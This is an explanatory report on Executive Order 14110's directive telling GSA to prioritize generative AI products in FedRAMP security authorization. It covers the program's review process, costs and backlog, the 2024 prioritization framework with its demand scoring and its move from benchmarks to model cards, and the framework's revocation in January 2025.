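# Executive Order 14110's directive to GSA on prioritizing AI in FedRAMP

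## How FedRAMP reviews cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's common security review for cloud services, which are software and computing capacity that agencies use over the internet and that run on a company's machines. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up the program in 2011 so that the government could examine a product once and every agency could reuse the result. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys shared goods and services for the government, runs it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence told GSA to write a framework for moving certain AI products up the FedRAMP queue. How much this could help a chatbot maker depended on where in the process products waited and for how long.

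### Why a chatbot needs an authorization

A hosted chatbot comes under FedRAMP because employees type federal information into it. When a civil servant pastes a draft contract into the chat window, the text goes to the provider's servers, and the agency no longer has full control of it. OMB requires a cloud service that holds federal data to have a FedRAMP authorization, according to FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* (2022), a guide for cloud providers. An authorization is the program's finding that the service has passed its security review (since May 2026 the program has called it a "certification"). Language models convert text into numerical tokens before processing it, but a GSA spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* said that federal information in "tokenized" form still counts as federal information.

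Agencies use some cloud services that have no FedRAMP authorization of their own. OMB exempted private clouds that serve a single organization from inside a federal facility from the requirement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Cloud Security* (2024) that nine agencies had told OMB they were using unauthorized services in the first quarter of fiscal 2023. An AI developer could also sell through a cloud company that already held an authorization. OpenAI reached agencies through Microsoft, and Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop. The requirement therefore most affected AI companies that wanted to sell directly to the government.

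### One product's path in late 2023

A company that wanted to offer agencies a chatbot from its own servers first had to establish the product's impact level, which rates the damage a security failure could do as low, moderate or high. The level determines which set of security controls the service must meet. By GAO's count, about three quarters of the authorizations that major agencies were using in April 2023 were at the moderate level.

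The company then needed backing from within the government. One way to get it was to find an agency sponsor, a federal agency willing to lead the service through its first authorization. A product could stall at this stage, before any security work had begun, because the sponsor pays for a review that other agencies later use. Four of the providers that GAO questioned had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies told these providers that they wanted the product but not the costs of sponsoring it, such as hiring extra staff or contractors. Schellman, an accredited assessment firm, tells its clients that it cannot say how long this stage will take.

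The other route to authorization was through the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The JAB chose up to 12 services a year and wanted proof of demand from the equivalent of six customers, as FedRAMP explained to providers. In an earlier round, the FedRAMP office had given one point for each proven customer and a quarter of a point for each potential one, GCN (2018) reported. This favored products that agencies already used. A new chatbot with no federal customers would have had to show demand through expressions of interest. A company that the JAB chose had 60 days to earn the label "FedRAMP Ready", which required an outside firm to vouch that the service was likely to pass. The label was optional for companies with an agency sponsor.

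The full security assessment came next. The provider wrote a system security plan, which describes every control and how the service meets it. A third-party assessor, an accredited independent firm that the provider pays, then tested the service and reported the results, and the provider drew up a schedule for fixing the problems found. Schellman estimates that the assessment takes roughly seven to ten weeks. Preparing for it could take much longer. Eight of the providers in GAO's study said the changes they had to make were costly and time-consuming, often because they had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them for the government. Two of them had to change how their services encrypted data. Some providers also complained that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently.

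On the sponsor's path, the agency then reviewed the whole package, sent questions to the provider and the assessor, and weighed the remaining risk. If a senior official accepted that risk, the agency issued an authority to operate (ATO), its permission to use the system. In 2017 FedRAMP's guide for agencies allowed about 12 weeks for the authorization phase, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP playbook walks agencies through the ATO process* (2017). In practice, authorization was slower and less predictable. Officials from five of the six agencies in the GAO review said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor an authorization. Four agencies blamed unprepared providers, while one provider blamed turnover among the officials who sign ATOs, because each new official had to learn the case from the start. The JAB did the equivalent review for the services it had chosen and issued a provisional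 ATO. One company told GAO that it had asked the JAB about its package for several months without getting an answer.

After an agency granted an ATO, the FedRAMP office still had to review the assessment plan and report before it listed the service as authorized. The best-documented queue formed at this stage. FedRAMP (2025) later acknowledged that by October 2024 final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes close to two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, while the plan was to complete 50 authorizations in the fiscal year. A company new to the program could expect the entire process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor.

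Those figures describe the program a year after the executive order, and they come from a team announcing its own success in clearing the backlog (it had since cut final review to under 30 days). The nearest figure for late 2023 comes from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that complained in December 2023 that a new product review often took 12 to 18 months. The alliance wanted changes to the program, so it had reason to stress delay. But officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, who had no product to sell, also told GAO that the FedRAMP office was slow to review packages after the agency had issued its ATO.

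Once the service had its authorization, other agencies could reuse the package. Each agency must accept the risk for itself, so each one reads the package and issues its own ATO, as FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Path* explains. A chatbot could therefore face another wait at each new agency, but the agency did not have to commission a new assessment. In April 2023 there were 300 authorized services, and the 24 major agencies were using a total of 1,478 authorizations, or about five per service.

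### What an authorization cost

Neither agencies nor providers kept good records of their costs. Five of the six agencies that GAO questioned could estimate what they had spent on sponsoring services between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all the estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, with a few as low as $12,000 and one at $706,000. Eight providers reported costs from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

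The reported costs vary partly because providers counted different things and partly because their actual costs differed. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and rebuilding its infrastructure. GAO had selected a small group of agencies and providers and warned that their experience did not represent everyone's. Even the low end is a lot of money for a young company with no federal contract yet. A member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which Congress created for FedRAMP, called the cost a barrier to entry for small businesses, in comments reproduced in the committee's *Annual Report to Congress and the General Services Administration (GSA) Administrator* (2024).

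GSA could do little about most of this process by changing the order of reviews. It controlled the FedRAMP office's own reviews and had one of the three seats on the JAB. Other parties handled the search for a sponsor, the engineering work, the outside assessment and the sponsor's review, and even the highest-priority product would still have to go through those steps.

### What the review tests and what it leaves out

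FedRAMP examines how well a service protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of federal data, which are standard criteria in information security. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the data, integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means that authorized users can access it when they need it. For a chatbot, an assessor would ask who can read the stored conversations, whether an intruder could change them, and what happens when a server fails.

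FedRAMP reviewers check whether federal data is secure inside a system's technical boundary, not whether a chatbot's answers are good. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of the program, used an accounting system as an example, telling FedScoop that "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two." In these reviews, "integrity" refers to protecting stored information from tampering, not to the truth of what a model writes. A chatbot that invented a regulation could still pass if it kept the conversation secure.

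GSA kept this division of labor for AI. FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (January 2024) states that the authorization process does not certify the nature or quality of what a product does, and that agencies remain responsible for judging that. Moving a chatbot to the front of the queue would therefore get its security reviewed sooner, but the agency that bought it would still have to judge its accuracy.

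### The 2022 Act and the 2024 memorandum

For its first eleven years, FedRAMP was based on an OMB memorandum. In December 2022, Congress wrote it into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which placed the program within GSA. Under the Act, an agency must check whether an authorization already exists before starting a new one. If one does, the agency must presume that the security assessment behind it is adequate for its own ATO, unless it can show a need for more or finds the package seriously deficient. The Act's provisions expire in December 2027.

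The Act, passed ten months before the executive order, also dealt with priorities. Section 3609(b)(2) requires the head of GSA to develop and post the criteria and process for "prioritizing and selecting" the services that will receive an authorization. GSA must consult the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology chiefs, and the FedRAMP Board, a new panel of up to seven senior officials or experts. The Board's statutory duties include advising GSA on the order in which services get their security assessments. GSA therefore already had the power and the duty to set priorities when the executive order told it to use that power for AI.

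OMB did not bring its policy into line with the Act until July 2024, when its director, Shalanda Young, issued memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024). The memorandum rescinded the 2011 rule and restated the program's scope as cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf. It excluded search engines and services that provide commercially available information without collecting any from the government. Young also instructed GSA to write priority criteria that reflect agency demand and favor critical or emerging technologies that agencies might otherwise be unable to get. She wrote that an authorization is "not an endorsement" of a product.

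The largest change was in who makes decisions. The FedRAMP Board replaced the JAB but took over only part of its work. The Board sets requirements and advises GSA, and Young did not expect it to approve individual services. She created a new route for products without a sponsor, the program authorization, in which FedRAMP's director approves a service that several agencies could reasonably be expected to use. Agencies would also be able to try a service for up to twelve months under a temporary authorization.

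The transition went badly for companies waiting for JAB authorization. FedRAMP (2024) told providers in August 2024 that the JAB had paused work on several services it had already chosen, for reasons unrelated to the services. FedRAMP offered program authorizations to a limited number of them and promised to open the route to everyone later. Representative Nancy Mace complained in September 2024 that the administration had closed one path before it had another ready. Her complaint was fair, because in January 2025 FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* (2025) still listed authorization through a federal agency as the only available approach. A new AI company therefore still had to look for an agency sponsor, as it would have in 2023.

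## What the order told GSA to do, and why

The directive, section 10.1(f)(ii) of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is a three-sentence paragraph that deals only with which products get attention first. It did nothing about the search for a sponsor. The first two sentences bind GSA, and the third is advice to officials at other agencies, who controlled much of the wait.

### The text of the directive

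President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and gave the head of GSA 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to "develop and issue" a framework for setting priorities in FedRAMP. GSA announced a draft on January 26, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this met the president's goal. But the order called for GSA to issue the framework, not a draft, and GSA released the final version on June 27, five months late. GAO's September 2024 review of the order lists January 2024 as the due date but still rates the requirement "fully implemented" based on the June document.

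The order told GSA to coordinate with OMB's director on the framework and to consult the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, plus any other agencies it thought relevant. In federal drafting, a duty to coordinate is usually stronger than a duty to consult, though the order defines neither term. The committee was not entirely independent of GSA, since its chair, Ann Lewis, also directed GSA's Technology Transformation Services and spoke of FedRAMP as "our" program. GSA's *Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee February 15 meeting agenda* set aside fifteen minutes for Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director, to brief members on the program's response to the order. The draft framework had been public for almost three weeks by then, but the committee could still influence the final version.

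Biden asked for a framework that set priorities among "critical and emerging technologies", a category wider than AI. The order takes the term from a list that the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, issued in February 2022 and could update. GSA had to start with generative AI, which the order defines as the class of models that produce synthetic text, images, audio, video or other digital content by imitating the data they take in.

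Within that class, Biden named particular products:

- chat interfaces based on large language models, such as ChatGPT;
- code-generation and debugging tools, which write software or find errors in it;
- the application programming interfaces (APIs) associated with these products, which let an agency's own software send requests to a model without anyone typing into a chat window;
- image generators that work from a prompt.

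A tool that generates speech or music was not eligible for priority in the first round because it is not on this list, even though it is generative AI under the order's definition. A system that only flags suspicious tax returns was also ineligible because it is not generative.

A product also had to have the listed function as its "primary purpose", which the order does not define. A standalone chatbot clearly passes. An email program with a drafting assistant seems to fail, because people buy it for email. The test would have stopped companies from claiming priority by adding a chatbot to an ordinary product. A large cloud platform that offers a language model alongside hundreds of other services is a harder case, which the order left to GSA. It is also unclear whether the test applies to image generators, because they come at the end of the sentence, after the words "as well as".

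The second sentence required the framework to apply for at least two years from the date GSA issued it. That minimum was sensible because a newcomer could spend two to three years in the program, and a shorter priority might have expired before the newcomer reached final review. Counting from June 27, 2024, the two years would have run until June 2026. The requirement did not bind the next president, who revoked the order in January 2025.

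Biden set no target for the number of AI products to authorize and no time limit for reviewing one. He did not tell GSA to relax the security requirements, and GSA said in January 2024 that they would stay the same. GovWin's *Cloud Technology in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a market analysis for government contractors, predicted two days after the signing that AI companies would move to the front of the queue. This was right about the FedRAMP office's own queue, but FedRAMP's January draft limited the priority to the program's own work and left sponsoring agencies to manage theirs.

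The directive's third sentence addresses those agencies' chief information officers, chief information security officers and the officials who sign ATOs. The Biden Administration "encouraged" them to prioritize generative AI and other emerging technologies when granting ATOs, and to use continuous authorization where feasible, which means monitoring a system's security continuously instead of reapproving it every few years. Neither step was mandatory. The directive also provided no money for sponsors, so agencies that could not already afford to sponsor an AI product still could not. The order does not explain why it encouraged these officials instead of requiring them to act. One likely reason is that an ATO records an official's own decision to accept a risk, and ordering officials to favor certain products would have weakened their responsibility for that decision.

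### The order's other rules on federal use of AI

Section 10.1 of the order covers how agencies manage and use AI themselves. Several of its provisions affect whether a civil servant could use a chatbot at work.

| Provision | Who acts | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1(b) | OMB | Issue guidance on agencies' use of AI | March 28, 2024 |
| 10.1(f)(i) | All agencies | Avoid broad bans on generative AI (advice) | No date |
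| 10.1(f)(ii) | GSA | Issue the FedRAMP framework | January 28, 2024 |
| 10.1(f)(iii) | Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Write guidance on generative AI for federal workers | April 27, 2024 |
| 10.1(g) | Technology Modernization Board | Consider putting AI projects first for funding | November 29, 2023 |
| 10.1(h) | GSA | Make it easier for agencies to buy AI through government-wide contracts | April 27, 2024 |

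The OMB guidance contained most of the rules on risk. OMB issued it on the day it was due, as memorandum M-24-10. Under the order, the guidance had to require each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who would promote AI and manage its risks, and require the largest agencies to set up AI governance boards. It also had to include minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order's examples include checking data quality, testing for discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and letting them ask a human to reconsider an adverse decision. In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which requires minimum practices for "high-impact" uses and lets Chief AI Officers waive specific requirements, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

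Other provisions covered funding and purchasing. GAO found that the Technology Modernization Board, which recommends agency technology projects for a central fund, began considering whether to prioritize AI in November 2023 and invited agencies to propose projects. The order suggested a resource guide as one way for GSA to help with purchasing, and in April GSA (2024) released a guide to buying generative AI. It gives contracting officers questions to ask and recommends trying tools in test environments before making a large purchase.

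The guidance and instructions issued under these provisions did not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, under Section 10.1(i). Broadly, these are systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handle classified information. Biden left them to a separate memorandum. The FedRAMP directive therefore concerned ordinary government work, such as drafting letters and writing software.

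### Stated reasons

The order's stated reason for everything in subsection (f) is to advance "the responsible and secure use of generative AI in the Federal Government". Its general principles add that the government will "remove bureaucratic obstacles" and ensure that agencies adopt AI that is safe and respects rights. The order does not explain why FedRAMP in particular needed to prioritize AI.

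GSA came closer to explaining the directive in its statement on the signing, in which Lewis said FedRAMP would move cloud-based AI products into the authorization path "so that agencies have the tools they need" to serve the public. FedRAMP responded the next day with a blog post, "FedRAMP's Role In The AI Executive Order", which *FedRAMP and Federal Cybersecurity Market Roundup October 2023* (Sherman, 2023) listed among that month's news for cloud providers.

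Two weeks later GSA's head, Robin Carnahan, tied the order to the wider overhaul of FedRAMP. At a November 15 forum on OMB's draft of its new FedRAMP policy, she told more than 400 attendees that the government needed an authorization process that could keep up with fast-changing technology, and that the order made this work "all the more urgent", according to GSA. Both officials talked about speed and access, but neither said which agencies lacked which tools.

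### The restrictions of 2023 and the inferred reason

The directive's placement suggests a more specific reason. It comes right after 10.1(f)(i), in which Biden discouraged agencies from imposing "broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. He advised them to restrict particular services after a risk assessment and to give staff access to secure and reliable tools, at least for experiments and for routine tasks with little effect on anyone's rights. Agencies could hardly offer secure tools if few had passed a security review, and the directive would increase the number that had. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's commentary on the order also presented the FedRAMP framework as a way to enable this alternative to bans.

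Many agencies had imposed blocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blocked ChatGPT and similar sites in early May 2023 and warned staff about data breaches and the accidental release of privileged information, according to Federal News Network. On June 9, GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, issued a letter blocking public chatbots on the agency's network and devices, with exceptions for research and for queries that used only public information. Shive was concerned that employees could leak federal data to a platform not authorized to hold it, and that a model could train on the data and later reveal it to others. GSA, which ran FedRAMP, was thus restricting its own staff's use of the kind of product that Biden would soon ask it to prioritize.

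Other agencies took similar steps. The Space Force paused the use of government data in web-based generative AI on September 29, citing data security among other concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023). An Energy Department spokesperson described its block on ChatGPT as temporary and as groundwork for later use, according to FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*. The Agriculture Department rated ChatGPT's risk "high" in March and in October barred employees from using generative AI in official work. OpenAI disputed the relevance of a vulnerability the department had cited.

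The fullest survey, FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, also found that some agencies were more permissive. The Department of Homeland Security conditionally approved four tools, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude 2, for use with public information. The State Department did not rule out any type of software.

Some of these policies directly support the inferred reason. The Interior Department told employees not to enter nonpublic data into a generative AI system "unless or until" the department had authorized it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) based its guidance on an existing ban on putting sensitive data into unapproved systems. At agencies like these, an authorized product would have removed that obstacle. It would not have restored access to the public ChatGPT website, but it would have given staff an alternative.

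Some agencies had concerns that a FedRAMP authorization doesn't address. NASA cited limited accuracy in addition to security, and the EPA had legal questions. Several agencies could also get a language model through cloud companies they already used. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was working with Microsoft and Google, and that the VA had contracts with cloud companies that offered generative AI.

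Later evidence suggests that FedRAMP was an obstacle but not the main one. When GAO asked twelve agencies in 2024 and 2025 about their difficulties with generative AI, officials at GSA, NASA and the VA said the time FedRAMP authorizations took had delayed their purchases of commercial products. All three had restricted chatbots in 2023. But ten of the twelve agencies said that existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, could hinder their use of generative AI, and eight had trouble obtaining technical resources. A faster security review would not have solved either problem.

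Competition is another possible motive. Elsewhere in the order, Biden promised an open market in which small developers could compete, and warned about dominant firms' control of cloud storage and computing power. An AI company that could get its own authorization faster would depend less on selling through Microsoft or Amazon. But the order never connects this aim to FedRAMP, and priority did not make an authorization cheaper. GovWin, which saw little sign of cloud-based AI in its data on federal use, had a simpler explanation. It concluded that the White House expected use to grow and wanted to prepare for it.

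### Risks outside the security review

FedRAMP reviews only security, so a faster review could let civil servants use chatbots before anyone had examined their other risks, such as inventing facts or treating some groups unfairly. Officials at five of the twelve agencies in GAO's 2025 study said generative AI can produce biased or false output. Defense Department and NASA officials added that some users trust a system's results too much and do not understand how it reaches them.

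Biden assigned those risks to OMB, which would write the rules, and to each agency, which would apply them to its own uses. A good argument for this arrangement is that the danger depends heavily on the task. The same model might summarize a public report or draft a denial of benefits, and a central reviewer who sees only the product cannot judge both uses. Prioritizing AI also left the security standard unchanged, so a chatbot that passed early under the framework would still have passed without it, only later.

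The timing was less well planned, because Biden made GSA's framework due two months before OMB's guidance. In December 2023, when GSA was supposed to be writing the framework, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that agencies still had no government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI, and that they could not manage it consistently without any. If everyone had met their deadlines, FedRAMP would have started prioritizing AI products before the rules for using them existed. This did not happen because GSA was late, publishing the final framework three months after OMB's guidance, M-24-10.

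The bigger weakness is that the order required minimum practices only for uses that affect rights or safety. It asked OMB only for recommendations on outside testing, independent checks of vendors' claims, and safeguards against misleading output. Using a chatbot to summarize a contract may therefore fall outside the mandatory practices, even though a wrong summary can be expensive. Staff could also begin using a general-purpose chatbot to sort benefit claims after using it only for emails. The minimum practices would then apply, but only if somebody at the agency noticed the change, and FedRAMP's security review of the product would not reveal it.

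For everyday uses, the reply depends on how well each agency wrote and enforced its own rules. By 2025, eleven of the twelve agencies that GAO studied had guidelines on appropriate use, and all twelve said they trained staff to protect federal information when using generative AI. Six said they had difficulty keeping their policies up to date. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, the agency canceled the 2023 letter that contained its block and adopted a broader directive on assessing, buying, using and monitoring AI. But GAO found in 2025 that GSA still limited its staff's use of commercial generative AI to publicly available information.

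## How GSA's 2024 framework worked

In both the draft of January 26, 2024, and the final framework of June 27, GSA would choose a few kinds of technology, then a few products of each kind, and start reviewing those products' security ahead of others in the queue. Most of the changes between the two versions concerned how a company proved that its product qualified.

### Choosing the technologies

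GSA meant the framework to outlast the current interest in chatbots, so it set up a procedure for choosing future technologies. Under FedRAMP's draft, the councils of federal chief information officers and chief information security officers would nominate technologies at least once a year. The FedRAMP office would turn the nominations into a list of up to three "capabilities" (things a product can do, such as generating images). It would also report whether it had the staff, expertise and money to review such products, and whether industry and the third-party assessors understood the technology well enough. The FedRAMP Board would then approve the list. The office and the Board would each aim to finish their step in a week, and the office would take about two months to write the new criteria and forms.

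The first list did not go through this procedure. The Board did not exist in January 2024, and President Biden had already named the products he wanted, so FedRAMP planned to adopt his list without asking the Board. The first annual update would have been due by June 2025, but GSA withdrew the framework in January 2025.

The draft listed three capabilities: chat interfaces, tools that write or debug code, and image generators. It treated an API as another way to access them. In the final version, GSA made general-purpose APIs a fourth capability. MeriTalk reported that GSA wanted to prioritize both tools that employees use directly and models that agencies or other cloud companies build into their own software, without making the two compete for the same places. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the final framework still allowed only three capabilities at a time, so GSA's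 first list exceeded the limit.

### How a provider applied

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a provider became eligible for priority only after a third-party assessor had completed the security assessment. By then the provider had already done the engineering and paid the assessor, both among the largest costs of an authorization.

The provider then filled in two forms, which FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) describes. One explained what the product did and which capability it offered. The other documented demand, and the provider had to submit one for each customer or potential customer. FedRAMP could contact the people named on the forms to check the claims. It planned two application windows a year and promised an answer within 30 days after each window closed, slower than the draft's target of one week per request. A product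 that did not qualify went into the ordinary queue.

GSA also let prioritized services use government data for general AI training only if the customer opted in, according to its *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). This addressed one of the fears behind GSA's 2023 block on chatbots.

### Three services per capability

GSA expected to prioritize up to twelve services at first, three for each of four capabilities. The draft was inconsistent about what would count toward each limit of three. According to its summary, further products would return to the ordinary queue once FedRAMP had *prioritized* three with the same capability, but according to the next page, the priority would end once three had *achieved authorization*.

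The difference matters if a prioritized product is delayed. Suppose FedRAMP prioritizes three chatbots and one spends a year fixing security problems. A fourth chatbot has to wait in the ordinary queue if the limit counts prioritized services, but it can still be prioritized if the limit counts authorized services, because agencies have only two to choose from.

The final text uses both counts, but for different purposes. FedRAMP would set a target for how many services to prioritize and, if too many qualified, would choose among them. A capability would stay on the list until the target number of services was "available within the marketplace", according to a passage quoted in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools*. The marketplace is FedRAMP's public catalog, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy took the phrase to mean authorized services.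 So did two Sheppard Mullin lawyers, Bourne and Alvarado (2024), in *Summer Heat Ramping Up*, though their summary closely follows the draft's wording. On this reading, three services could be prioritized in the first round, and a capability would leave the list once enough services were authorized. GSA could also raise the number if agencies wanted more. The final text did not specify whether a fourth product could replace a stalled one before the next round.

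### The demand score

FedRAMP measured demand with points. A provider needed at least 3, including at least one current customer.

| Type of customer | Points each | Most that could count | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal customer | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| Indirect customer | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Potential customer | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |

FedRAMP's own example is a company with one current customer, two indirect customers and four potential ones:

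1 + (2 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.25) = 3

That company just qualifies. The threshold was half the equivalent of six customers that the JAB had required for its places.

The framework's definitions made the test easier to pass than it looks. An agency counted as a "current" customer if it was merely willing to work with the company on its authorization, so an agency sponsor qualified. Indirect customers were other FedRAMP-authorized cloud services that used the product; resellers did not count. Potential demand included state and local governments that used the product, federal users of the company's ordinary commercial version who wanted to switch, and agencies whose requests for information or bids the company had answered in the previous 18 months. Each agency counted once, but agencies within the same department counted separately.

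A newcomer with a sponsor and eight answered requests from different agencies would therefore score 1 + (8 × 0.25) = 3. Answering a request is weak evidence that an agency wants the product, and FedRAMP also accepted a company's own sales plan if it was based on agencies' needs and spending. The cap on potential customers limited how much such evidence could add to a score.

A company with no sponsor could earn up to 4 points from the other two categories, but it would still fail without a current federal customer. The framework therefore did not help companies stuck at the first stage of the FedRAMP process, finding a sponsor.

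Companies with established federal business had the biggest advantage when places ran short, because FedRAMP would then choose the products with the most demand. A newcomer whose only current customer was its sponsor could score no more than 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A rival with six current customers would score at least 6 and always rank higher, even if the newcomer had the better product. GSA did this deliberately, saying it had changed the formula after the draft to focus on providers with current demand, "not just future demand".

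The choice is defensible because agencies can reuse an authorization, so reviewing a product that ten agencies want saves more work than reviewing one that only one agency wants. But it works poorly for new technology. OMB's rules were supposed to keep agencies from putting federal data into an unauthorized cloud service, so an AI company selling directly to the government for the first time would have had few current customers to report. The choice probably favored companies that had already persuaded several agencies to back them.

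### From benchmarks to model cards

GSA received more than 200 comments on the draft in less than two months. The biggest change GSA made in response was to how FedRAMP would check that a product offered the kind of generative AI it advertised.

The draft relied on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. A provider had to give its result on at least one benchmark from outside the company and explain why the test was relevant to its product. GSA planned to accept only models that scored in the top quarter of a benchmark's leaderboard. The draft offered seven benchmarks for chat interfaces, including MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and HumanEval, which tests whether short programs written by the model work when run. It offered two benchmarks each for coding tools and image generators.

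The plan had weaknesses. A company could choose the benchmark on which it did best, and a chatbot could qualify through its programming ability because HumanEval was on the chat list. The draft discouraged companies from using their own tests, such as OpenAI's HumanEval, but allowed it if they disclosed the connection. GSA also described the scores as a check on eligibility, not quality, but a top-quartile rule does measure quality because it excludes chatbots that score lower.

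Before comments closed, Eric Mill, GSA's director of cloud strategy, said the main question for commenters was whether the agency was measuring the right thing, according to Federal News Network's *GSA’s emerging tech framework is a priority setter for AI*. Ryan Palmer, a senior adviser to FedRAMP at GSA, later told Federal News Network that commenters generally liked benchmarks but asked how they related to agencies' different uses. For example, an agency that wants help summarizing medical records learns little from a model's score on school science questions. The FedRAMP office also cited the fast pace of AI development, which would have forced the office to keep revising the tests and passing scores.

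In the final version, a provider instead submitted public links to model cards, in which developers describe their models' intended uses and limitations. GSA explained that FedRAMP would use the cards to confirm that a product had the advertised type of capability, not to judge how well it worked (Nextgov, *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech*, 2024).

Model cards suited that narrow purpose better and did not need constant updating. But they were weaker evidence, because developers write their own cards, and a card describes the underlying model, not necessarily the product an agency would buy. Dropping the benchmarks also removed the only performance test from the selection. Among eligible products, demand scores decided which got a place, so a weak chatbot would rank above a strong one if it had more agency customers.

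### Objections and GSA's replies

Priority got a product into FedRAMP's review sooner but did not shorten the review. FedRAMP wrote in the draft that authorization would take about as long as it did for similar products, and in June GSA promised only "an accelerated start". Agencies and assessors would have to speed up their own parts of the work for the whole process to go faster. GSA argued that prioritized products should meet the same security standards as other products, which ruled out an abbreviated review.

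A head start could still have been valuable, because the queue was long. Nearly 90 services were waiting in October 2024 and 50 authorizations were planned for the year, so the last service in line would have waited about 21 months. A service at the front could have avoided most of that wait. The actual saving would probably have been smaller, because the queue became shorter. In December FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, and it says it completed 131 authorizations through its traditional process by the following September.

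Palmer said commenters complained about the limit of three. A vendor could fairly argue that GSA was picking winners, because the first three chatbots to pass would face little competition for a while and agencies that adopted them might not want to switch later. Mill acknowledged that vendors might dislike the limit, but he told Federal News Network that FedRAMP served the entire cloud market and that the rush to adopt AI must not make the backlog worse for everyone else. The October figures support his argument, since twelve AI services would have taken almost a quarter of the 50 planned authorizations and delayed the services behind them by about three months. Without a limit, that delay would have grown with every AI company that qualified.

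Palmer replied that the numbers were flexible and that "prioritization is not a blocker", since other AI products could still go through the normal process. They could, but that process had a long queue. GSA's case for a limit was sound, but its method of filling the places is harder to defend, because ranking by demand let companies that already had the most government customers go first.

The draft also warned that, under the "primary purpose" test, products with generative AI "embedded within a broader product" might not receive priority. A company whose case-management software included a writing assistant might therefore not get priority, even if caseworkers would have used the assistant more than a separate chatbot. The test came from Biden's directive. The separate API category helped indirectly, since other companies could later build a model authorized as an API into their products.

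Under the final framework, companies that already had an authorization instead had to work with the agency official responsible for it and file a significant change request, which asks for approval to alter an authorized service. Mill said FedRAMP was already seeing existing services add AI features. But the Business Software Alliance, the trade group that had complained about slow reviews, said these requests often took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP later acknowledged that the requests had slowed access to emerging technology and new features across the government, because a few overburdened agency security teams held up approvals. Bourne and Alvarado reported that FedRAMP began a pilot in July 2024 to let providers make some changes without advance approval.

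This objection was therefore stronger than GSA's replies. The test kept the priority list manageable, but it excluded many of the AI tools that agencies were most likely to encounter, which were those inside software they already used. Those tools had to go through a slow procedure that the framework did not speed up. A new company whose product merely included AI also had to wait in the ordinary queue.

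### What is known about the results

The first application window opened on June 27, 2024, and closed on August 31. FedRAMP was due to announce its first decisions by September 30. By January 2025 it had replaced the fixed windows with rolling applications, according to FedScoop, which gave no reason for the change. The first round may have drawn too few qualified applicants, or GSA may have wanted to respond faster to new products.

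No public list of services chosen under the framework can be found, and GSA does not appear to have announced how many companies applied. FedScoop named no chosen services when it reported the end of the framework, and GSA did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no update on their progress with FedRAMP. FedRAMP's (2026) log of website changes does not list any service prioritized under the framework in its entries from January 2025 onward.

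An announcement was due in the fall of 2024. A list of FedRAMP's web pages hosted by the University of California, Santa Barbara, includes blog posts up to October 15, 2024, but none has a title announcing chosen AI services. The same list has at least six posts from 2021 to 2023 whose titles announce the companies chosen to work with the JAB, so FedRAMP had often published such decisions before. FedRAMP may have announced its AI choices later or elsewhere, or it may have informed applicants privately, as its guidance required, without publishing the results.

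In the draft, FedRAMP planned to report each month how many prioritized services were authorized, in process or not started. Those figures do not seem to be public. Even a company chosen on September 30 would have had less than four months of priority before the framework ended. For most of the last two months, nearly all of FedRAMP's staff were working on the general backlog.

Agencies could access leading AI models without waiting for the framework. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with larger cloud companies, and that FedRAMP had cleared several authorized providers to offer AI tools to the government.

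The framework's effect on access is hard to measure because new AI tools could reach agencies through Microsoft or Amazon whether or not GSA prioritized anyone. The framework was more useful to developers that wanted their own authorizations, which OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering.

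## The framework's withdrawal and the AI priority of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. On January 28, FedRAMP removed the 2024 framework's page from its website, citing the revocation, according to its log of website changes (FedRAMP, 2026). A person with direct knowledge confirmed to FedScoop that the prioritization program no longer existed. The framework was supposed to last at least two years but had lasted seven months.

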